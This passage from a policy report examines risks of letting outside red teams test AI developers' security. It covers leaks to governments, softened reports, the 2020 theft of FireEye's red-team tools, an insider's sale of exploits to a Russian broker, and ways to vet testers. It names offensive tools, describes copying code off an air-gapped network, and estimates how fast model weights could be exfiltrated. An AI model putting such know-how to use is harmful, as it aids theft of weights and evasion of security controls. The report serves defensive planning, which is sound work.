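For a red team, stolen credentials and lingering access are the most obvious problems, since the team's work consists of collecting passwords and footholds. The framework's general principles also apply. People should get only the access and information they need, and access should expire on a set date. Attackers do target assessors. METR (2026) disclosed that thieves stole a key to public AI models in March 2026 and ran up a large bill. In May, other intruders probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through an entry point that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes that nobody obtained sensitive information, but considers both incidents near misses.

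Google supported the RUSI project, and a developer has an interest in rules that limit what outsiders can see, so any control that mainly protects a company from embarrassment deserves close scrutiny. But Hurel and colleagues also criticise the present situation, in which developers restrict access out of security concerns and evaluators lack the information they need. Their framework covers private evaluators but not government regulators or law enforcement, so it can't be used to judge whether a private team is safer to admit than an agency.

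### How findings could reach an agency anyway

A red-team report on an AI developer would interest intelligence services, including friendly ones. The developer's own government could get the report from a private firm in at least four ways.

The firm may have government contracts. Irregular, for instance, has worked for both the UK government and AI developers. An agency that hires the firm isn't entitled to read its reports for other clients, but a manager at the firm who wants the next government contract has a reason to be helpful. Many US defence contracts also require a contractor to report a break-in on systems that hold sensitive defence information, and to give the Pentagon access to the equipment and information it needs to investigate. If the firm keeps an AI developer's report on the same server as its defence work and a foreign spy breaks in, American investigators could copy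 the whole disk, including that report.

Personal ties are harder to map. Former operators have friends at their old agency, and some serve in the military reserve, typically for a weekend a month and two weeks a year. A tester might look for a way into a developer's cluster on Friday and serve with a Cyber Command unit on Saturday. Her contract would still forbid her to pass on what she learned, but she would still know it. The developers have such ties too. In 2025 the US Army made OpenAI's then product chief, Kevin Weil, a reserve officer. Paul Nakasone, who had run both the NSA and Cyber Command, joined OpenAI's board and its Safety and Security Committee in 2024. These ties don't suggest that either man has passed secrets to the government. But if OpenAI were concerned about people with links to the NSA, hiring a private firm would do little to address that concern.

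Testers may also have good reasons to tell the government about some of what they find. A red team might discover tools that a real foreign intruder left in the developer's network, and its members may know exactly whom to call at their old agency, which might recognise the intruder within hours. The US Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 was meant to encourage such reports, and gave companies legal protection for sharing signs of attack and details of vulnerabilities. It did not override private contracts, so a confidentiality clause could still bind the firm. The client and the firm should decide before the test who will contact the government and how quickly, because an embarrassed client might otherwise wait for weeks while the theft continued.

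Finally, a valid subpoena or search warrant can force a firm to hand over its findings despite a confidentiality agreement, and a court can sometimes forbid the firm to tell its client. Some companies commission security reports through their lawyers, hoping that legal privilege will protect the reports, but this can fail. In 2020 a federal court ordered the bank Capital One to give customers who were suing it a report on a data breach, although the bank's lawyers had arranged for the security firm Mandiant to write the report. The judge found that the bank would have needed a similar report anyway.

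A government can also demand information directly from the developer instead of the testing firm. In a 2023 executive order, President Biden directed the Commerce Department to make developers of the most powerful models report how they protected their weights. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but another president could issue a similar one. Whether findings stay private from the government therefore depends more on the law than on who carries out the test.

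Still, the agency learns much less through a private firm than it would if it were invited to run the test itself. Agency testers inside the network see the systems directly and can notice things unrelated to the test. A subpoena produces documents, but it requires a legal basis and usually leaves a record. The informal routes leave no such record, but the agency is likely to get only a fragment of the findings through them.

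### Why a firm might soften its report

A firm that depends on the developer for its income may be too loyal to it. Without lying, the firm can rate a critical flaw as "high", accept a scope that excludes the weakest system, report the worst finding only by telephone, or write at length about the one attack the defenders caught.

Suppose a firm makes $2 million a year in profit from one developer and expects the work to last another five years, so it has $10 million at stake. If a harsh report raises the chance of losing the client by 20 percentage points, reporting honestly costs the firm $2 million on average. If exposure of a softened report would cost it $20 million in other business, softening pays whenever the chance of exposure is below 10 percent. If only the client reads the report, the chance could easily be below 10 percent.

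METR at Anthropic and Transluce at OpenAI avoid the most direct form of this problem by taking no payment. A commercial red team has to be paid, and although donors could perhaps fund it, they would be subsidising companies that can afford the bill. Anthropic holds that evaluators should own no equity in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it financially or operationally. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic concedes that nobody has settled how to fund independent evaluation. Under that partnership, Anthropic and the consulting company Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for it. Accenture makes money by helping businesses and governments use AI, so it has commercial reasons to stay on good terms with a leading developer.

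Goodfire's arrangement with OpenAI is the closest to an ordinary red-team contract. The findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use them to improve their work, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire refused. The refusal counts in Goodfire's favour, but an assessor still has a conflict of interest if its client might one day buy it, and rules about fees would not cover that.

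Nor does refusing payment make an assessor independent. It still needs access, and the developer can narrow that or decline to renew it.

### Terms that deal with both dangers

Preventing leaks can conflict with preventing softened reports. If the findings stay with the developer, they are harder for an agency to obtain, but the developer can also suppress them more easily.

Disclosing conflicts of interest is the easiest remedy, and OpenAI's protocols for its assessors include both disclosure and cooling-off periods. A red team should disclose its government customers, any reserve service, the share of its revenue that comes from this client and any ownership links. Some testers may be legally unable to name a government customer, but the firm can at least say that a conflict exists and assign someone else. The market is so small that nearly every experienced firm will have something to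 disclose, so the client also needs rules for handling disclosed conflicts.

One such rule separates government work from private work, with different staff, managers and computers for each, and perhaps a year's wait before anyone moves between them. This deals well with the shared server and fairly well with the helpful manager. It does little about old friendships, and a firm with ten testers may be too small to divide.

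The client can also keep custody of the data. METR's staff at Anthropic use the company's equipment, and Transluce works on devices that OpenAI provides. If a red team's notes, passwords and drafts never leave the client's machines, the red team has little for a thief to steal or a court to demand. An agency that wants them must approach the client, which can contest the request. But a client with sole custody can also delete embarrassing records.

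A cryptographic fingerprint would reduce that risk. It is a short string calculated from a file, and changing even one letter of the file produces a different string. Reconstructing a detailed report from the string alone is practically impossible. Each evening the testers could send an outside body the fingerprints of that day's activity logs, which their tools record automatically, while the logs themselves stayed with the developer. The outside body could later visit, check that the logs still matched their fingerprints, treat any missing log as a warning, and compare the logs with the final report. If it did this for one test in five and always recognised a softened report, the chance of exposure would be 20 percent, twice the break-even point in the example above.

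CBEST encourages rotating testers, which adds a different check because a new firm may find a vulnerability that the last one left out of its report. Bringing in another company is less dangerous when the client keeps custody of the findings.

The most useful contract term would require the testers to send a short summary directly to a third party. The summary could state whether they reached a dummy copy of the weights, what head start they had, how many days they took, whether the defenders noticed, which systems the client excluded, and how many serious findings remained open after a month. The client could add comments but not edit it. Like the reports that banks share under CBEST, it would leave out technical details an intruder could use.

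A committee of the developer's own board is the easiest recipient to arrange, but it shares the company's interest in good news. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) goes further and argues for publishing the evidence, because nobody can develop safety standards from opaque judgment. That argument concerns the risk of losing control of AI. Publishing the full evidence about break-ins would help thieves, but a developer could publish most of a summary of the findings after fixing the weaknesses.

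The remaining candidate to receive the findings is a public body. The Institute for Security and Technology notes that with only about five leading developers, a government-run assessment could be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors. That independence would be from the developers, not from the state. Private firms could do the hacking, while a civilian regulator with no hacking mission and no exploits to protect received the summaries and questioned the testers. The developer would then have to trust the government with its test results, but not with access to its network.

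## The theft of FireEye's red-team tools in 2020

In December 2020 FireEye, an American firm that investigated break-ins and ran red teams for its clients, disclosed that a state had broken into its network and stolen some of its testing tools. FireEye was one of the best-known firms in its field. Its chief executive, Kevin Mandia, had investigated intrusions for the US Air Force. He said the firm ran more than 600 red-team exercises a year.

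### From a second phone to SolarWinds

In late November, a security alert showed that someone had registered a second phone to receive login codes for an employee's account. Mandia told two House committees in *Prepared Statement of Kevin Mandia, CEO of FireEye, Inc* (2021) that this often happens when new phones come out. But FireEye's staff found that the employee had not registered the phone, so somebody else was using the account.

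More than 100 employees joined the investigation. The earliest trace of the intruders was on a server running SolarWinds' network-management software. Mandia said at the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Hearing on the Hack of U.S. Networks by a Foreign Adversary* (2021) that a SolarWinds update contained 18,000 files, and that investigators had to turn its programs back into more than a million lines of low-level code before they found the back door. FireEye told SolarWinds on 12 December and published its findings the next day. Senator Mark Warner believed that the whole SolarWinds operation would otherwise have stayed hidden, according to The Record's *Sen. Warner Says U.S. ‘Underestimate[s] and Underreport[s]’ on Russian Hacks*.

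Once inside FireEye, the intruders stole the keys and tokens that let them log in as employees. They then searched email and documents for keywords, concentrating on particular people, mainly those who worked with the government. They continued for several months, sometimes working for three hours one day and then doing nothing for a week.

FireEye told the US securities regulator that the attacker "primarily sought information related to certain government customers", according to the filing reproduced in Board Cybersecurity (2020). The company had seen no evidence that anyone copied data from the main systems where it kept customer information from its investigations and consulting work. Customer information could still have been taken from elsewhere. The intruders had been reading email, for example, and a draft report attached to an email might not have been in a main system.

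Mandia at first blamed only an unnamed country with first-rate hackers. In April 2021, the White House's *Imposing Costs for Harmful Foreign Activities by the Russian Government* (2021) named Russia's foreign intelligence service, the SVR, as responsible for the SolarWinds operation. US intelligence agencies had high confidence in that judgement. Britain also blamed the SVR that day, according to Janes. The US Treasury's *Treasury Sanctions Russia with Sweeping New Sanctions Authority* (2021) adds that the SVR stole red-team tools from an American security company. It doesn't name the company, but the description matches FireEye.

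### The stolen kit

According to FireEye (2020), the stolen tools ranged from short scripts that automate reconnaissance to complete attack frameworks similar to Cobalt Strike, a program that many red teams use. Picus Security's *Tactics, Techniques and Procedures (TTPs) Utilized by FireEye’s Red Team Tools* sorts 60 of them by origin. It classes 43 percent as publicly available tools and 40 percent as FireEye's own work, and could not identify the other 17 percent. These are some of the tools based on public code:

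| Tool | What it does |
|---|---|
| Beacon | Controls a captured computer from a distance, using traffic that looks like ordinary web browsing |
| PuppyHound | Collects the data that BloodHound needs to map routes to powerful accounts |
| KeeFarce | Takes stored passwords from the memory of a running password manager |
| NoAmci | Stops Windows from scanning for malicious code |
| SharpZeroLogon | Uses a known Windows flaw to get past a login check |

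None of the stolen tools contained a zero-day. Picus lists 16 flaws that the tools exploited, in products such as Windows, Outlook and the gateways that let employees connect from home. The oldest flaw has a CVE number from 2014, and ten of the 16 have numbers from 2019 or 2020. Exploits like these work against a client that is slow to install fixes.

FireEye published more than 300 countermeasures with its announcement, and the number had passed 500 by February 2021. Many were detection rules, which describe a pattern in a tool's files or network traffic so that a scanner can flag a match. FireEye also listed the flaws that people needed to patch. The rules were useful against exact copies of the tools, but Picus warns that attackers can easily change some of the details the rules look for. The rules also put FireEye at a disadvantage, because its clients' defenders could now recognise its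 red team.

CISA's *Theft of FireEye Red Team Tools* (2020) reports no known misuse of the stolen tools in December, and FireEye's Mandia reported none in February. In April the Treasury still described misuse as a possibility. These reports suggest the tools weren't misused in the first few months, but they can't rule out later use. An attacker who runs a lightly modified public tool leaves few clues about where the copy came from. Trend Micro's *Red Team Tools in the Hands of Cybercriminals and Nation States* lists leaked source code as one way attackers get such tools.

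The SVR may not have needed the tools for attacks. FireEye doubted that they would add much to the thieves' abilities. At the Senate hearing, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, suggested that Russian intelligence targets technology companies partly to learn what they know about it and how they look for it. A red team's tools are useful for this because they show which attacks a leading security firm already understands.

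### How much a red team can do without zero-days

FireEye ran hundreds of red-team exercises a year and apparently did much of that work with known flaws and well-documented methods. Britain's CBEST tests likewise found mostly ordinary weaknesses. FireEye's experience also suggests that clients who buy an ordinary red-team exercise shouldn't assume the testers will bring secret exploits.

FireEye's statement covers only the stolen tools. The company may have kept zero-days elsewhere or bought them for particular clients. The kit also dates from 2020, before testers could use an AI model to search a client's software for new flaws.

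The main difference between FireEye's testers and the intruders was the intruders' unusual care with credentials, not the testers' lack of zero-days. Mandia thought the intruders probably had zero-days, but most of what he described them doing inside FireEye involved stolen credentials. Many attackers capture an administrator account that opens everything, but Mandia said this group obtained separate credentials for each system it wanted, which took more work. A commercial team with twelve weeks has good reason to use the administrator account instead.

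The SVR also had far more people. Smith told senators that Microsoft's engineers had estimated the work behind the whole SolarWinds operation and concluded that it took at least 1,000 skilled engineers. That matches the headcount RAND gives for an OC5 operation. Microsoft's figure is a rough inference from what it could see, and as a victim it had some reason to present the attackers as overwhelming. Senator Ron Wyden objected to that impression. The Internal Revenue Service had told him that it installed the same SolarWinds software on a server with no internet connection, so the malware couldn't contact the hackers.

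Wyden's example shows how a private team could have tested for most of this attack. A client could have let the team start on the SolarWinds server, as if it already had a back door. The testers would soon have learned whether the server could reach the internet, which passwords it held and whether anyone noticed them using those passwords. This would have required patience and a realistic starting point more than a zero-day.

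### Security firms as targets

Spies had targeted security companies before. In 2011 intruders stole information about the login-code devices that RSA, an American company, supplied to its customers. Attackers then used it to try to break into the defence contractor Lockheed Martin. In 2015 the Russian firm Kaspersky found intruders in its network who were interested in its new technology and its investigations of state hacking groups. FireEye had both information that could help attackers reach its customers and information about what defenders had learned.

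Such attempts have become routine. In April 2025, the American security company SentinelOne published *Top Tier Target*, which describes North Koreans applying for jobs there under false identities, ransomware groups looking for ways into its product, and Chinese state hackers targeting organisations connected with its business and customers. Uren (2025), in *Security Vendors Are Constantly Being Attacked*, could not remember a security company describing the range of threats against it in such detail before. SentinelOne's *Follow the Smoke* reports that hackers also broke into the business that handled hardware logistics for its employees. SentinelOne checked its own systems and found that the attackers had not got in. A small red-team firm might not have the staff to check so thoroughly, or to notice that a new tester had invented an identity.

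A testing firm collects information that would otherwise be scattered across its clients. It may hold passwords its testers captured, diagrams of each network, and reports of weaknesses the client has not yet fixed. A spy who wants one company's model weights could find such a report more useful than all of FireEye's stolen tools. The tools might help a little against thousands of targets, but the report would show which server to attack and which alarms had failed to go off.

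The evidence that spies use stolen red-team reports against clients is weaker than the evidence that they want to get into security firms. FireEye confirmed the theft of tools but not of client reports, and RSA, Kaspersky and SentinelOne did not disclose the theft of any red-team reports. But a spy who used a stolen report would look much like any other skilled intruder, so the victim might never learn about the theft. The intruders at FireEye also looked for information about government customers, which suggests that they were at least as interested in the clients as in the tools.

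### Are the secrets safer with a government?

The NSA has suffered a more damaging theft of tools than FireEye did. In 2016 a group called the Shadow Brokers began publishing hacking tools stolen from the agency, and in April 2017 it released the EternalBlue exploit. Microsoft had issued a fix a month earlier, but many organisations had not installed it. Claims Journal's *Cybersecurity Firm FireEye Says it Was Hacked by Nation State* (2020) reports that, in the US government's view, North Korea and Russia used the stolen tools in devastating attacks around the world. One was NotPetya, which Smith said damaged 10 percent of Ukraine's computers. The NSA's tools did more harm because they were better, so a private firm that works with known flaws has less to lose from a theft. That advantage will shrink as private teams use AI models to stockpile zero-days.

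A developer has more reason to worry about a report describing its own network, and that report wouldn't necessarily be safe with the government either. The SolarWinds operation reached at least nine US federal agencies as well as FireEye. An agency might store the report on a classified network that is much harder to enter, but it would probably also keep the report for longer, and the developer would have little power to make the agency delete it. A developer that hires a private red team can set its own terms for how long the report is kept and when it is deleted.

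### What an AI developer can demand

The most useful of those terms would require the testers to work from the client's machines, as METR's staff do at Anthropic, so that anyone who breaks into the testing firm finds almost nothing about the client. A server that sends phishing emails must be outside the client's network, but the client can rent it and wipe it afterwards.

This fails if the testers reach the client's machines through their employer's login system, because intruders who can log in as the firm's employees can reach those machines too. The client should issue the accounts itself and tie each one to a physical security key. Someone who knows the testers should approve every new device. At FireEye, that check would have stopped the intruders from registering the second phone, though perhaps not from using the credentials they already had.

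Short-lived credentials limit the damage from a theft. If a tester's credentials expire every evening, a spy who finds a copy the following week can't use it. The client should also change every password that the testers captured as soon as the test no longer needs it. But expiry doesn't stop someone who can make new credentials. In about 15 percent of the SolarWinds cases that Microsoft investigated, the intruders had forged proof of identity, which they could do only after gaining extensive access to the victim's network. The client therefore has to take special care to protect the system that issues credentials, and must not let the testing firm run it.

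Deleting data shortens the time during which a thief can find it. Suppose, using invented rates, that a state breaks into a testing firm once every 25 years on average and stays for six months each time. If the firm keeps a report for five years, the chance that an intruder is present at some point during that time is roughly 22 percent (5.5 divided by 25). Deleting the report after one month lowers the chance to about 2 percent (7 months divided by 300). Deletion helps a lot but doesn't remove the risk, because an intruder who stays for months, as FireEye's did, can copy each new report before the firm deletes it.

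Deletion also has to include backups and email, which is where FireEye's intruders looked early on. It is simpler if the report never leaves the client and the firm keeps only its contract, invoices and the signed authorisation it would need in a dispute like the one in Iowa. The client should store the report away from the network it describes, or a thief who gets into that network will find a description of how to reach the weights.

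The firm will still have its own tools, which an employee could steal, as Peter Williams did when he sold exploits from Trenchant, a maker of hacking tools. Its testers will also remember what they found, and contract terms about data can't prevent a spy from befriending one of them.

The contract should also require the firm to tell its clients within a day if it suspects a break-in, even before it knows what the intruders took. FireEye's lawyers advised that the law did not require it to disclose the intrusion when it did. Mandia said the company told its government customers before it told the public, but another firm might wait for months while a spy knew a client's unrepaired weaknesses.

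Fear of losing business may not be enough to make a firm careful. Sebenius (2020) reported in *Cybersecurity firm FireEye discloses that it was hacked, sending its shares spiraling* that FireEye's shares fell by as much as 9.8 percent on news of the theft. But according to Cybersecurity Dive, the company had record revenue of $248 million that quarter, and its discovery of the SolarWinds back door brought in more customers. FireEye had earned some of its goodwill with customers by being open about the theft. Dropping every firm that admits a break-in would encourage others to keep quiet, so clients would do better to penalise late notice.

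## Peter Williams and the sale of exploits from Trenchant

Peter Williams was an executive at Trenchant, a unit of the American defence contractor L3Harris. Between 2022 and 2025 he stole eight exploit components from Trenchant and sold them to Operation Zero, a Russian broker that advertises the Russian government as a customer. They were far more dangerous than the red-team tools that outsiders stole from FireEye. A US judge sentenced Williams to 87 months in prison on 24 February 2026.

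Trenchant finds zero-days, writes exploits for them and sells the exploits to intelligence agencies in the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, according to the security newsletter Zero Day. Those agencies use them against targets that have not consented. Trenchant is therefore not a red team, and an AI developer can't use the case to estimate how often testers betray their clients. But private red teams and exploit companies both hire former intelligence staff and depend on a few people with rare skills and a great deal of access. Williams's thefts are a good guide to what such a person can take and how long an employer can fail to notice.

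### How the code left an air-gapped network

Williams, an Australian, worked for his country's signals intelligence agency from about 2007 to the mid-2010s, according to *Peter Williams, Ex-ASD, Pleads Guilty to Selling Eight Exploits to Russia* (Uren, 2025). Zero Day's *The Sad Decline of Trenchant Exec Who Had Everything* reports that one of his early jobs there was to examine security products before Australia used them on classified networks. By 2016 he had joined one of the two Australian companies that L3Harris later merged into Trenchant.

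Williams became Trenchant's general manager, the title press reports usually give him, only in October 2024, two and a half years after his first sale. His rank therefore explains less about the sales than his network access does. As a "super user", he could see all the data on Trenchant's secure network, including the hacking tools and the logs of everyone's activity.

The network was air-gapped (not connected to the internet). Williams copied code from it onto a portable hard drive, in both Washington and Sydney, and moved the code to a personal computer. There he removed anything that pointed to himself or the company, according to Zero Day's *Trenchant Exec Who Sold His Employer's Zero-Day Exploits to Russian Buyer Sentenced*, and sent the code to the broker in encrypted form. The charges in the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States of America v. Peter Williams* (2025) cover seven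 trade secrets stolen between April 2022 and June 2025, and an eighth that he passed on that summer.

### What he earned and what Trenchant lost

Williams signed a separate contract for each component under the name John Taylor. The first, in April 2022, was worth about $240,000, with further payment due once Operation Zero confirmed that the exploit worked. Another, in December 2023, was for $2 million, in line with a price the broker had advertised publicly. He also agreed to keep some exploits working after the sale, in one case for $10,000 a month.

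These terms explain why reports of his earnings differ. The contracts were worth up to $4 million, but he received $1.3 million, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*. Much of the difference was money for later support or for exploits that kept working. The Treasury wrote of "millions of dollars paid" in a notice that digicat reposted as *Treasury Sanctions Exploit Broker Network*, but the U.S. Department of State's *Designation Of Russia-Based Zero-Day Exploits Broker And Affiliates* (2026) also gives $1.3 million. The $1.3 million figure is better supported, though Zero Day notes that the court papers describe it only as upfront payments, so the total could be a little higher.

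The estimated loss of $35 million is much less reliable. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Pleads Guilty* repeats it, but Zero Day traces it to Williams himself, who told the FBI that two of the eight components were worth about that much. Prosecutors asked for $35 million in restitution. In May 2026 the court ordered Williams to pay $10 million on top of an earlier $1.3 million. The companies' evidence of their losses is sealed, so outsiders can't check either sum.

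Neither sum covers harm to the people whose devices may have been hacked. The Treasury alleges that Operation Zero resold stolen exploits to at least one unauthorised user, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie. *L3Harris faces scrutiny over lapses in downstream due diligence* (Franceschi-Bicchierai, 2026) reported that Russian spies and Chinese criminals had used an iPhone hacking toolkit that L3Harris probably built. Pixel Envy's *L3Harris, a U.S. Military Contractor, Likely Built ‘Coruna’ iPhone Hacking Toolkit* cautions that nobody has shown publicly how that toolkit leaked. It would therefore be wrong to blame Williams for the leak.

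### The thief who supervised the investigation

In October 2024, Trenchant learned, apparently from the FBI, that a foreign broker had some of its code. The company began an internal inquiry and had Williams oversee the person running it. The inquiry found no compromise of the secure network, except that a former employee had once connected an air-gapped device to the internet.

In February 2025 Williams told a developer on a video call that Trenchant suspected him of working for another firm. The company suspended the developer and later fired him. He told TechCrunch that, according to colleagues, the company suspected him of leaking Chrome exploits, which he couldn't have done because he worked only on iPhones. Prosecutors said Williams stood by while a subordinate took the blame.

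Williams kept selling after he discovered that a South Korean broker was using code he had sold to the Russians. In June 2025 he signed a $500,000 contract for the eighth component, which he delivered days before meeting FBI agents. At that interview he told them that the most likely way to steal the code unnoticed was for someone with access to copy it onto an external device. On 6 August the agents showed him receipts for his cryptocurrency payments, copies of his contracts and evidence of his anonymous email accounts. He confessed and said he had taken the code the way he had described in the first interview.

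The first warning came thirty months after the first sale, and only because the code had turned up on the market. An AI developer is less likely to get such a warning, because brokers resell exploits, while a state that has bought stolen model weights can run them in secret and has strong reason not to share them.

### Burnout, debt and a good salary

Williams told the court that he had suffered from depression and anxiety since early 2020, and his brother wrote that he was under heavy financial pressure as his family's only earner. His wife said she had urged him to step back from work and he had refused. Prosecutors answered that Trenchant had paid him more than $2.25 million between 2022 and 2025, and that he wanted a grander life. He spent over $715,000 on luxury holidays in those years. Both accounts may be true, since he may have felt short of money even on the $775,000 he earned in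 2024.

His lawyer also argued that the exploits were commercial products, not classified government tools, and that Trenchant could sell them without the government's permission. That may matter in law, but it made little difference to the damage, which Uren judged to be almost as serious as that from an intelligence agency leak. Similarly, if a private red team used AI models to build its own stock of zero-days, secrecy laws might not protect them, but they could be worth millions to a foreign buyer.

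### Incident responders who attacked companies

A second case comes from ordinary commercial security. Companies call in incident responders after a break-in, and like red teams, these responders learn a great deal about their clients' weaknesses. In an October 2025 indictment, the U.S. Department of Justice (2025) charged two incident responders, Ryan Goldberg and Kevin Martin, over attacks with ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays.

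Goldberg managed incident response at Sygnia. Martin and their accomplice, Angelo Martino, negotiated with ransomware gangs for clients of another firm, DigitalMint. The three men rented their ransomware from the BlackCat gang in return for 20 percent of any ransom, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Two Americans Who Attacked Multiple U.S. Victims Using ALPHV BlackCat Ransomware Sentenced*. CyberScoop's *Former incident responders sentenced to 4 years in prison* reports that they attacked five companies in 2023, including a drone manufacturer and a doctor's office. The only one that paid was a medical company, which gave them about $1.2 million. Goldberg allegedly told the FBI that he did it to get out of debt, according to court records cited by CyberScoop.

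Martino's other crime is the closer parallel to a dishonest red team. While negotiating for five DigitalMint clients, he secretly told the gang how much each was willing to pay and how much its insurance would cover. The five paid a combined $75.3 million, according to CyberScoop. He didn't have to steal code or break into any system, because the clients had given him the information for his work. A red-team tester could betray an AI developer in the same way by telling a spy which server to attack.

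Goldberg and Martin each got four years in prison, and Martino got 70 months. Both employers said they fired the men once the authorities alerted them, and nobody has accused either firm of taking part. When Goldberg and Martin pleaded guilty, the U.S. Department of Justice publicised advice to vet outside incident responders carefully before hiring them. CyberScoop calls the case extreme and rare, which seems right, but it is hard to know what a careful client would have found in 2022.

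### What vetting can find

Vetting covers several different checks, and each would have had a different chance of catching these men.

| Check | What it can find | Chance of catching these men |
|---|---|---|
| Identity, past jobs and criminal record | Invented careers, false names, convictions | Poor: all three Americans and Williams had real careers in security |
| Credit and court records | Unpaid loans, lawsuits, bankruptcy | Possible for Goldberg, if his debts were on record |
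| Review of income and spending | Wealth that a salary can't explain | Uncertain for Williams, who was very well paid |
| Polygraph | Sometimes an admission | Unknown |
| Monitoring of computers at work | Unusual copying, new devices, odd hours | Good for Williams, if someone else had watched the logs |

The financial review is less useful than it looks. Prosecutors counted about $1.3 million of indulgent spending by Williams, but his pre-tax pay over the same period was well above that. A reviewer who saw the holidays and cars might reasonably have thought he could afford them. Credit checks, by contrast, flag many people with debts, nearly all of whom are honest.

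A polygraph records breathing, sweating and blood pressure while an examiner asks questions. In 2003 the US National Research Council illustrated its weakness with an imaginary workforce of 10,000 people, ten of them spies. If examiners set the test to catch eight of the ten, nearly 1,600 innocent people would also fail. If they set it so that only about 40 innocent people failed, eight spies would pass. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer, passed two polygraphs while spying for Moscow. Agencies still use the test partly because some people confess when they face it. US law bars most private employers from screening staff this way, so a developer generally couldn't require a testing firm to polygraph its staff.

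Every check made at hiring also goes out of date. Australia's signals agency presumably vetted Williams when it hired him in about 2007, some fifteen years before his first sale. He dated his depression to 2020, and his brother said the money worries came during the years of the thefts, so vetting in 2007 could not have found either.

The problem grows with the size of the team and the length of the contract. If each tester has a 1 percent chance per year of falling into serious debt or developing a serious grievance, the chance that at least one of ten testers does so over five years is about 40 percent (1 − 0.99⁵⁰). Most people in that position would still do nothing wrong, but the firm should want to know about it, and can't find out from a check it ran five years earlier.

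Continuous monitoring is meant to fill this gap. Automated searches can report a new arrest, lawsuit or bankruptcy within days, but they can't detect resentment over a missed promotion, which a manager or colleague is more likely to notice. Testers also have to feel safe reporting their own problems. If a tester expects to lose her job for reporting a gambling debt or asking for treatment for depression, she will hide the problem, and a foreign service can then use the secret against her.

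### What a developer can require of its testers

Since vetting will miss some people, an AI developer should arrange the test so that one disloyal tester can do only limited damage.

The contract should name everyone who will work on the test or see its findings, and let the developer refuse any of them. The list has to include managers and system administrators, because a client that checked only the hands-on staff at a firm like Trenchant would have overlooked an executive who could see everything. The firm should also tell the developer the same day if anyone on the list resigns or comes under investigation.

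Two people should have to approve each step of work on the systems nearest the weights. If each independently had a 2 percent chance of being disloyal, the chance that both were would be 1 in 2,500. But colleagues may not be independent. Martin joined DigitalMint after Martino's conspiracy had begun, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Florida Ransomware Negotiator Who Extorted and Attacked Multiple U.S. Victims Sentenced*, so a rule that paired two DigitalMint negotiators could have paired two criminals. Pairing a tester with one of the developer's trusted agents, who already know about the test, is better. This takes some staff time but doesn't alert the defenders. Anthropic announced in May 2025 that it already required two people to authorise access to its model weights.

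The developer should make testers connect through a gateway that it controls, which records every command and the screen. The testers and their managers shouldn't be able to read or change the recordings. Somebody has to review at least a sample of them, because recordings that nobody watches will only help after a theft. If the firm suspects a leak, someone from outside should investigate, because at Trenchant the investigators reported to Williams, who had stolen the exploits.

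Decoy weights, the meaningless files that testers try to steal in place of the real ones, can also help identify a dishonest tester. The developer can fill each tester's decoy with different random numbers and keep a copy. If part of a decoy later turns up for sale, the developer can tell which tester it came from. Williams removed identifying details from Trenchant's code before he sold it, but a thief can't do the same to a decoy without destroying the file, because the numbers themselves identify it. This only catches a tester who mistakes the decoy for the real weights or tries to sell it as real, so the developer still has to keep the real weights out of reach.

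Weights are easier to keep out of reach than exploits, because exploit code is small and weights are enormous. If the weights take up two terabytes, a thief could copy them in about 33 minutes over a connection that carries one gigabyte a second. If the developer limits all outgoing traffic from those servers to one megabyte a second, the same theft takes 23 days. Anthropic described limits of this kind in its 2025 announcement. But the limit doesn't stop a thief from copying the weights onto a portable drive, and a pocket-sized drive can hold two terabytes. The servers that hold the weights therefore need disabled ports and locked cabinets, and testers who enter the building should leave their own devices outside and be searched on the way out.

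None of these measures stops a tester from telling a spy about a weakness in person. The developer can make what the spy learns less useful by fixing the weakness quickly and by telling each tester only as much about the network as the test requires.

### Proposals to vet people who work with advanced AI

Proposals for security checks on AI developers' staff would also affect outside testers, since a developer is unlikely to accept weaker checks on people whose job is to break in. RAND's 2024 report on model weights recommended running programmes to detect disloyal insiders and letting fewer people access the weights. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, went much further that year in *Situational Awareness*, an essay series that called for security clearances, extreme vetting, regular integrity tests and constant monitoring. The US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 told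 agencies to help developers guard against insider threats but set no rules for vetting.

Both sides of the debate over using private companies for this work can cite Williams's case. Uren expected governments to press exploit companies for better personnel security, and thought agencies couldn't realistically do all such work themselves. But L3Harris was already a defence contractor and, in Uren's view, probably had fairly strict procedures. Stricter written rules might not have helped while the man under suspicion supervised the inquiry.

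A developer that wanted government-grade vetting would also need the government's cooperation, because companies can't get security clearances for their staff without a classified contract. A private investigator can interview references and search public records, but has no access to intelligence files that might show a candidate's contacts with a foreign intelligence service.

The privacy objection is strongest against financial and medical checks. An employer that reads its staff's bank records every month learns about their divorces, donations and sick relatives, and could misuse that knowledge in a pay dispute. An outside vetting company could hold the records and report only whether it had a concern. That would be a real improvement, although it would create another set of sensitive records for spies to steal.

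Whether to consider nationality in hiring is a harder question. Some governments can put pressure on loyal people by threatening relatives who still live under their control. But a ban on foreigners would exclude many talented people. The think tank MacroPolo, using papers from a leading 2022 conference, found that 38 percent of the top AI researchers at US institutions had earned their first degree in China, slightly more than in the United States. US law also forbids many forms of hiring discrimination by citizenship or national origin unless a law or government contract requires it. And nationality would have been a poor guide in these cases, since Williams came from one of America's closest allies and the three ransomware attackers lived in Georgia, Texas and Florida. It makes more sense to consider what hold a particular government has over a particular person.

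Strict vetting would also slow hiring when good testers are already scarce, and some of the best would take jobs where nobody asks about their finances. The developer can reduce both problems by vetting fewer people more thoroughly. In Sella Nevo's example of 50 employees who can read the weights, cutting the list to ten raises the chance that all of them stay honest from about 36 percent to about 82 percent, even without extra vetting.

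## Hack-for-hire firms and commercial intrusion vendors

A tester with a clean record can still work for a hack-for-hire firm, which breaks into systems for paying clients without the owners' consent. This work takes many of the same skills as red-teaming and some of the same software, so an AI developer needs to know what else a testing firm sells before letting it into the network. BellTroX in India, NSO Group in Israel and i-Soon in China sell these skills in three quite different ways.

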